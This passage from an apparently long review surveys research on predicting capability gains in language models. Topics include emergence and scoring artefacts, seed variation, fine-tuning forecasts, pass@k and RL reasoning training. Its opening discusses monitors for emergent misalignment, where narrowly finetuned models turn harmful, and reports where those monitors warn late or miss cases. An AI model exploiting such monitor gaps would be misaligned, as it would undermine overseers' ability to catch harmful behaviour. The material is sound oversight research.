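A monitor can detect a change very accurately and still give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, starts to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. The monitor tracks how the model's internal activity moves along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking.

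The monitor separated dangerous checkpoints from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.989. But of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behaviour appeared in only four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and late in four. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a lightweight way to decide when to run more demanding tests. It needs recalibration for new models. One version missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger model, and still missed 16% of them after they refitted it.

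In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (November 2026), De Negri, Sartori and colleagues studied the difference directly. Their example is a failure within a single response, where a model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. They marked the token where each loop began and set each alarm's threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger it. The main alarms were probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a signal from the model's internal activity.

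| Model and alarm | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same figure for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, length rule | 0.999 | 0% | 25% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Apertus, probe | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama, probe | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral, probe | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The length rule goes off only when a response reaches the limit. Every loop runs to the limit, so the rule identifies loops almost perfectly, but always too late. The probes on Apertus and Llama gave early warnings, though these may have partly reflected response length, because loops tended to begin after the point where a healthy response would have ended. On prompts from new sources, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

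Even the best of these probes would raise many false alarms. About 32 in every 1,000 Apertus responses ended in a loop. The probe would flag about 21 of these in time, but it would also flag about 54 healthy responses, so fewer than a third of its early alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only means generating a response again. It would be a much bigger problem if each alarm interrupted the training of a large model.

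### Abilities that nobody has named

Howe's method starts with a known ability. The researcher has to know what copying is to define the event, and how copying works to choose the previous-token head as a signal. Researchers learned this by analyzing the internals of models that could already copy. Howe acknowledges that most of the abilities that worry AI developers have no known precursor.

Blocked runs are also hard to obtain, because a developer usually trains a leading model once and has no matching version that cannot gain the ability. Howe suggests building a library of blocked models by removing the data that teach a particular ability. This is easy for copying, which a model learns from repeated passages, but it would be much harder for a broad ability such as planning, which a model could learn from many kinds of text.

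Developers can use general signals, such as loss oscillations or slowing recovery, without knowing the mechanism behind a gain. But Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress that a sign of instability does not show what will change or when. Training can also become unstable without producing any new ability. At most, such a signal could prompt developers to test the model more widely, and they would still have to think of the right test.

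An alarm for one ability can also miss another that seems closely related. In the models that Şahin and colleagues trained without credit for copying, the ability to learn from examples appeared at about the usual time even though copying remained weak. Howe's combined alarm, which requires signs of copying, could well have failed to go off as that ability developed.

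## Jumps between smaller and larger language models

Howe's alarms track a single network through its training. Developers of large language models often want to predict what a larger model will be able to do from several smaller ones they have already trained. Average loss is fairly easy to predict because it falls smoothly as models grow, along curves known as scaling laws. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict because some stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply.

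### The jumps reported in 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of these cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got 1% of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

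In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite these figures but object to the word "emergence". In other sciences, it means that a system reorganises in a way that allows a simpler description of it, which need not happen abruptly. The two largest models in the figures also differ in size by a factor of 13, so the score might have climbed steadily between them.

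Even a model's own developers can misread a flat score. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance.

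### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a complete solution earns credit, the model's average score is pᴸ. For a ten-step task, the results are as follows.

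| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of getting all ten right | Average attempts per complete solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 70% | 7 | 3% | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | 3 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 1.1 |

A score that counts correct steps rises steadily from 5 to 9, while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero when the step count is 7. A small test makes the plateau look even flatter. At 50% per step, a model that tries 100 problems once each will solve none of them about nine times out of ten. Real steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula gives curves shaped roughly like the published ones.

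"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether jumps between model sizes come from the way answers are scored. Four models from the GPT-3 family had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers jumped between sizes, but when the researchers rescored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the original score. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, and these disappeared when the researchers used a score based on the probabilities the models gave to the answers.

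Schaeffer and colleagues also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. This would be weaker evidence if most of the tests used those scores anyway. The rescored answers are better evidence because only the scoring method changed.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved at model sizes where the ordinary scores were still flat. They pointed out that this improvement did not predict the size at which the scores would rise.

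A jump in usefulness can be real even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. If users can easily check answers, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is usable, though it needs many attempts. If nobody can check the answers, that model is useless, but one that is right 90% of the time may be very useful. A model's usefulness for a dangerous task can jump in the same way if a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent when it jumps on one score and improves steadily on another. For a forecaster, it matters more whether the steady score was available before the jump.

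### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some jumps remain even when performance is measured with a continuous score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested model checkpoints on two exams, C-Eval and MMLU, the second of which is multiple-choice and covers 57 subjects. Accuracy began to rise only when a model's training loss fell below a certain level, and so did the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous score.

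*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. On a test of common sense, scores improved steadily for one research group's models but rose and fell for another's. The two groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

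Poor training settings can hide a trend among small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They found no usable trend when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. The trend was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are harder to tune. Only 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A small model may therefore fail a task because it was trained badly, not because it is too small to learn it.

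### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the remaining jumps to chance. At a given model size, some training runs gain the ability and others do not, and increasing the size changes the probability that a run gains it.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As the models became wider or deeper, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that passed 20% accuracy rose mostly gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

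Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously, and still found the two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the grouping.

Models did need a minimum size to succeed. In a similar counting task, models with a single layer never learned to handle sequences longer than those in training, however wide they were. In the addition task, successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so a researcher who defined the threshold as the size at which a typical run succeeds would have placed it much higher.

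In the counting task, making the models wider sometimes lowered their average score because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. An average over runs can therefore make larger models look worse at a task when they are only less likely to learn it.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a public language model. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then continued its training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds.

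| Model size | Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Result across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All runs at about 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All runs at about 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25% on this exam, so a score near 0% means the model did not produce valid answers. The split is therefore mostly between runs that learned the answer format and runs that did not, which makes it weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. A second problem is that the lower layers started from the same weights in every run. The Pythia experiments by Baherwani and colleagues avoid this problem because each model was trained from scratch, but they cover only simple tasks. Even when all ten seeds of one size succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about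 74%.

A larger model may also settle more firmly on a wrong method. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, which requires moving the right verb to the front. Three-layer models clustered around 70% on the hardest sentences. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied a simpler, incorrect rule.

### How one run per size creates a threshold

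Researchers usually train one model of each size. Suppose that five models of increasing size have a 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% chance of learning a task. The odds rise gradually, but each model either learns the task or does not. There is a 72% chance that every model below some size fails and every model above it succeeds. A researcher who saw this pattern would probably report a threshold.

A second researcher who repeated the experiment could easily find the threshold somewhere else. It is equally likely to fall just below or just above the middle size (29% each). There is also a 27% chance that some smaller model succeeds where a larger one fails, which would look like ability declining with size.

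The success rate at a given size is similar to potentiation, the share of replays that succeed from a saved state. Both are probabilities that cannot be measured from a single history, and both can rise gradually before the visible outcome changes. But researchers set a model's size before training, so size does not build up during a plateau. It is a starting condition, like the wiring of the two simulated circuits that had the same score but different chances of success.

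Zhao and colleagues' results also do not show when a particular run's fate is settled. Replays from its checkpoints could.

A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both the chance that the next model will learn a task and how well it will perform if it does. The training loss may not help with the first estimate. Zhao and colleagues found that training losses across 80 seeds formed a single smooth group, even though the MMLU results were clustered.

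### Measuring very small success rates

One way to predict these jumps is to measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil. A model keeps trying a problem until it has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice, or has reached a limit such as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

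If the loss on each token of the right answer falls in the usual way, the success rate should depend on the number of parameters N as

success rate = exp(−c / Nᵃ)

where c and a are positive numbers fitted to the task. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and a tenfold increase in size divides the exponent by three. The next three models, each ten times larger than the last, would then succeed 2%, 28% and 65% of the time. An ordinary test would show nothing at the smallest size, but PassUntil could measure it and give the forecaster an additional point on the curve.

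Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They predicted the largest model's performance from the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, fitting a separate curve to each problem. For problems with too few successes, they also used the loss on a correct answer.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error relative to the actual rate |
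|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, series 1 | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code, series 2 | 4.402% | 4.279% | 3% |
| Reasoning about dates, series 2 | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emoji, series 2 | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error is by far the smallest of the four, so it overstates the method's usual accuracy. The forecast also did not extrapolate very far, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and used about 2.6 times as much computing power, because the training data grew in proportion. The method does not work for multiple-choice tests, where correct guesses would hide the small success rates it is meant to detect.

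Some tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, success increasingly outpaced the formula as models grew, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models failed 100,000 times in a row, which left too few measurements to compare with the formula.

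All-or-nothing scoring does not explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a task follows the formula, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that the models contain two circuits for the same task, and that one works better in small models but the other improves faster with size and eventually takes over.

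If that is right, the second circuit is an enabling change that even very fine measurement of the score would miss, because the score depends on the first circuit until the second overtakes it. The evidence for this is thin. A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better, but it also had more adjustable numbers, and the researchers did not look for the circuits inside the models. They also fitted the curves after seeing the results and did not use them to predict how a larger model would score.

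### Later work on repeated attempts

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later tested forecasts over much larger differences in computing power. They tried to predict how well the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, would solve school mathematics problems, measured by the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. Forecasts based on computing power were reliable only if they used results from models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power. For 10,000 attempts per problem, the minimum was about a thirtieth.

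They also used the probability that a model gave to a correct written solution, which had a much more stable relation to the success rate. They got nearly the same curve when they fitted it only to models trained with 100,000 times less computing power than the target. But the prediction errors were about the same as with the other methods. A forecaster would also have to predict what probability the larger model will give to the correct solution, because the relation only converts that probability into a success rate.

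Repeated attempts take a lot of compute, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan et al., 2025) studies how to predict the results of up to 1,000 attempts per problem from a budget of 1 to 100. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A small number of attempts may not be enough for this. Suppose a model fails a problem 100 times in a row. The problem may be impossible for it, or the model may have a 1 in 1,000 chance on each attempt, in which case it would still fail all 100 about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be zero in the first case and 63% in the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that this uncertainty remains even with an unlimited number of problems, if each gets the same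 fixed number of attempts. Any single forecast then depends on an assumption about how success rates are distributed. The paper recommends publishing the forecast with the full range of results that fit the data.

### Bringing a gain forward by fine-tuning

Another way to look ahead is to fine-tune a small model, which means training it further on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuned models begin to beat guessing earlier than models that only see a few examples in their prompt. The more examples they were trained on, the earlier the gain came.

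Snell and colleagues used this to predict when the gain would come without fine-tuning. They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public family of models, from the version with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on different amounts of data and fitted the formula

E(D) = a (log D)ᵇ + c

Here E is the training loss at which a model starts to do better than guessing, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted E for a model without fine-tuning. The researchers then compared this prediction with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

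The predictions were accurate on all four tasks when Snell and colleagues used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. They also left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead they could predict.

| Task | Computing power at the gain, compared with the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
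| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

These lead times are useful but short, since each leading model tends to use several times as much computing power as the last. One forecast for the mathematics problems also failed, even though another from an earlier checkpoint had succeeded. The larger models already existed, so the forecasts were tested on known outcomes.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the outcome. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, and even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16%. From fine-tuning experiments, the researchers predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta would have had to train such a model to test this. Nobody seems to have repeated the method on newer model families.

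The seed experiments also raise a difficulty for the formula, which gives one turning point for a task, with some uncertainty, and assumes that models with the same training loss have the same abilities. If two runs with the same loss can differ in whether they learn the task, the forecast should be a probability of success at each size. Fine-tuning several runs that differ only in seed would show how much the predicted turning point varies.

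### Abilities that are present and abilities that are close

A model that scores low on a task may already be able to do it without the test showing this, perhaps because of the prompt or the answer format. Or the model may be close to having the ability but still have something to learn, however little. The difference matters after release because a user can discover a prompt that brings out an existing ability at any time, while one the model has yet to learn requires further training.

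Repeated sampling leaves the weights unchanged, so any success comes from the model as it is. But a rare success may be luck. A program that guessed random three-digit numbers would solve about one in 1,000 addition problems with three-digit answers. For this reason, Hu and colleagues removed film titles that were common words from their emoji task. A success rate shows a weak ability only if it is clearly higher than the rate expected from guessing.

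Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it changes the weights. Snell and colleagues do not know whether it exposes an ability the model already had or speeds up a change that further training would have produced. They tried other ways of producing the gain early and found that changing the weights was important, but a model may need new weights just to learn an answer format. Direct selection for citrate use gave a clearer answer. The bacteria needed new mutations, so they had been close to the ability but did not yet have it. The same was true of the checkpoints that received transplanted attention patterns, since they could not find the right tokens on their own. Developers face the same ambiguity about fine-tuning when reinforcement learning improves one base model much more than another.

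Some of the Qwen2.5 runs that scored near 0% on MMLU probably had knowledge that their scores did not reflect, because their lower layers started with the weights of a model that could take the exam. Better prompts do not always reveal such knowledge. Wei and colleagues report that asking LaMDA models to write out their reasoning improved their answers to math problems only once the models had around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models could not use the prompt, so its failure to improve their answers did not show whether they had the other skills the problems required.

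A control experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on correct answers and another on the same questions with the answers shuffled, which would teach the format but not the task. If both copies then did equally well on new questions, and clearly better than guessing, the format was probably the obstacle. If only the copy trained on correct answers improved, it either learned something new or needed correct examples to use what it already knew. In that case, a gain after a few dozen examples would suggest that the model already had most of the ability, while a gain that needed many thousands would suggest that it learned much of the ability during fine-tuning.

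## Why the same reasoning training works on one model and fails on another

Fine-tuning on worked examples shows a language model what a good answer looks like. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. To train reasoning, developers use problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

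*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drew wide attention to the method. It describes R1-Zero, which started from a base model, one that has been pretrained to predict text but not trained further. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the developers gave R1-Zero no worked solutions, only automatic rewards for correct answers and proper format. It still became strong at reasoning, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added stages of ordinary fine-tuning to fix this in the final R1.

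Other groups soon got similar gains with small models, but almost always with Alibaba's Qwen models. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models.

A model can learn from this kind of reward only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose it writes 16 answers to each problem. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being correct, the model will get at least one correct answer to reinforce on only 1.6% of problems. With a 5% chance, it will get one on 56%. An earlier change that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5% therefore gives the model 35 times as many problems to learn from, even though 95% of its answers are still wrong.

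Giving the same reasoning training to base models with different earlier training is a kind of natural replay experiment. It is weaker than a designed experiment because Qwen and Llama differ in many ways at once, and outsiders do not know exactly what either was trained on. To find out which difference matters, researchers have to change one model's earlier training and see whether the result changes.

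### Two models and a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which both have about 3 billion parameters, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of training. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%.

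Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to count four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed them more often than the small one, but still rarely backtracked.

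To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown examples before repeating the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples to display chosen habits. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that was either rich or poor in the habits.

| What Llama received first | Countdown score after reinforcement learning |
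|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Examples with empty or meaningless reasoning | About 30% to 35% |
| Examples showing all four habits | At least as good as Qwen's |
| Examples showing the habits but reaching wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen's |
| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

The examples with wrong answers are the most informative because Llama could not have improved by copying their solutions. It must have gained something from the way they were written. Length alone can't explain the improvement, since the examples with meaningless reasoning were as long as those showing the habits. This is good evidence that the habits, or something closely tied to them, were an enabling condition in this game, but it doesn't show that all four were needed. Examples that included backtracking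 helped most, and when Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened the other two.

The experiment also produced a case of anti-potentiation. After fine-tuning on examples with empty reasoning, Qwen stopped exploring the habits during reinforcement learning.

Even in the successful run, Qwen went from writing comments, such as that a result was too high, to just trying one combination after another until it found the answer. Someone who examined only the final model could underestimate how much explicit checking had mattered earlier, as with the *gltA* mutation in the citrate experiment.

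### Changing the middle of training

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama respond to reinforcement learning on mathematics in general. When they trained the original 3-billion-parameter Llama this way, it tended to give an empty answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Its scores barely rose, and they fell on school mathematics problems.

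The researchers added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that continues ordinary text prediction on more specialised data. They first trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, nearly three quarters of them from filtered mathematical web pages. They then copied the model into three branches and trained each on another 20 billion tokens. The data included long worked solutions for one branch, short ones for another, and both for the third.

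| Version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama | Average on four mathematics tests before reinforcement learning | Result after it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.6% | Far behind Qwen2.5-3B |
| Short solutions | 25.5% | Slightly behind Qwen2.5-3B |
| Both kinds | 27.3% | Slightly behind Qwen2.5-3B |
| Long solutions | 23.5% | About equal to Qwen2.5-3B |

The branch with the lowest score before reinforcement learning finished with the highest. The differences between branches are small, and on one of the four tests a single question is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the reversal could be partly due to chance. Similarly, in a separate run, checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had comparable scores, but the later one did better after reinforcement learning. The extra 30 billion tokens had apparently prepared the model in a way that the ordinary tests did not detect.

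OctoThinker shows that Llama's design did not make its failure inevitable. It is weaker evidence about what was missing, because the mid-training used about 26,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues' experiment and also taught the model a lot of mathematics. Data quality clearly mattered, since in shorter trials one collection of mathematical web pages greatly improved the gains from later reasoning training, while another barely helped and left the model repeating itself.

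### Starting from successive checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) come closest to a true replay experiment in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and applied the same reinforcement learning to each.

After only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of school mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. From checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, runs with some random seeds did not improve at all. The share of successful runs in this range would measure potentiation, but Bansal and colleagues reported only the scores of successful runs in their main results.

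On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning helped less. A model four times as large scored higher both before and after the training but gained no more from it, so a higher starting score did not mean a greater capacity to improve. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining did increase the gain substantially.

### The test of many attempts

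If a base model already solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning may only make it succeed more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is all current methods do. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should still beat the base model when both get many attempts.

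With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more. This held for mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen.

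| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model eight times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has also lost the ability to solve problem B.

To check whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems the models could solve. The base model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck, showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues also found that base models assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, but checked this on only two randomly chosen problems.

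In this report's terms, Yue and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as refinement of abilities the base model already has. But they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did increase the number of problems the learning model could solve.

### Replies to the test

A model can learn to solve new problems during training even as the total number it can solve falls, because it may lose more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training. However, some of these problems may have had a small chance of success all along that 256 attempts did not reveal. In a second experiment, which avoids this difficulty, the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight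 attempts, and pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's level.

The losses seem to occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that training on a limited number of attempts can eliminate these rare successes, and that keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems protected them.

The order of training matters too. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to their checkpoints, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they fine-tuned on worked solutions first, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, as in Yue and colleagues' results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already supplied the solutions, so there were few left to discover through reinforcement learning. This can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' findings, because their mathematics experiments also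 used base models without fine-tuning.

The disagreement continued into November 2026 with Bangera and Gupta (2026), *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, which followed a small model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. The model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge before this training. That is fair for most of the problems, but we would not expect the 256-attempt figure to rise if training only made existing successes more frequent. Their better evidence is that the model's internal signals of reasoning mistakes hardly changed.

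### Controlling what a model has seen

Nobody can search all of a commercial base model's training data, so a skill that seems new may have already been in that data. Some researchers therefore build small models whose entire training history they know.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a model on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, which the model could already solve. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. The researchers call the 11 to 14 range the model's edge of competence.

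They also varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple two-operation problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When such problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

Zhang and colleagues think studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities because the studies used different kinds of tasks. Standard mathematics and programming tests cover material that base models have seen a lot of, so reinforcement learning has little left to add. Studies that found new abilities mostly used unfamiliar tasks.

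In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) went further by checking every step a model took. They invented a language with rules for replacing strings of letters. If one rule turns ae into c and another turns bc into a, a model can reduce bae to a in two steps. Pretraining contained only steps that applied a single rule. Solving the harder test problems this way took more steps than the length limit allowed, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as reducing bae to a in one step.

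The base model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning on easier levels, it reliably solved problems on the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. During training, the model first got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500.

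Abdulsalam and colleagues then changed the pretraining to find out what had made this possible. Models that had often seen one reducing step follow another developed shortcuts. A comparison model that saw as many reducing steps, but fewer in sequence, largely failed to do so. The enabling condition was therefore practice with sequences of steps, and counting how often each step appeared would not have revealed this.

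Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar result on simplifying logic circuits. In both tasks, much of the difficulty came from the length limit, so the model learned a new, more compact method for problems it might have solved more slowly with a higher limit. This is a narrower achievement than learning an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

Chess experiments give evidence for both sides. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had less than a 5% chance, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The model could already produce those unlikely correct moves, though rarely,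 so promoting them may be closer to refinement than to a new ability.

The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable on familiar material. It can also build new methods if the model already has the parts of those methods and sometimes succeeds on slightly easier problems. Pass@k can detect a weak ability before training, but it would have shown none on the hardest letter puzzles, where the base model had only the parts.

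### Could anyone have named the habits beforehand?

Gandhi and colleagues chose their four habits after seeing Qwen outperform Llama. The habits could have been counted earlier in both base models, but nobody had a tested reason to count those habits in particular. The researchers later predicted that adding the habits would help Llama, and it did. A stricter test would be to count the habits in base models from other families and publish a forecast for each model before training it.

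Researchers can also estimate a model's readiness from more general measures, without a list of habits to check. Bansal and colleagues found that a base model's pass@k predicted its pass@k after reinforcement learning fairly well. In the chess experiments, pretraining loss predicted the score after extensive reinforcement learning almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but predicted the score before reinforcement learning less well. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics. In both cases, though, pretraining focused on the subject being tested. A general model's average loss may be much less useful for predicting any one skill.

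*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a more practical forecast, which combines 20 test scores with results from repeated attempts to predict how well a checkpoint will use software tools after further training. A formula fitted to checkpoints from before step 500,000 tracked the results of later ones. That is a fair test of extrapolation within a training run, but both the early scores and the final results may simply have been rising with more training. The method has not yet been shown to predict a sudden change or compare unrelated models.

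A model's accuracy before reasoning training can be a misleading guide to whether the training will work. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that, of two checkpoints, the one with higher first-attempt accuracy collapsed during reinforcement learning while the other improved. *Sharpen Before You Adapt* (2026) compared a base model with two further-trained versions of it, R-Zero and SPIRAL, as they continued to learn from mathematics test problems.

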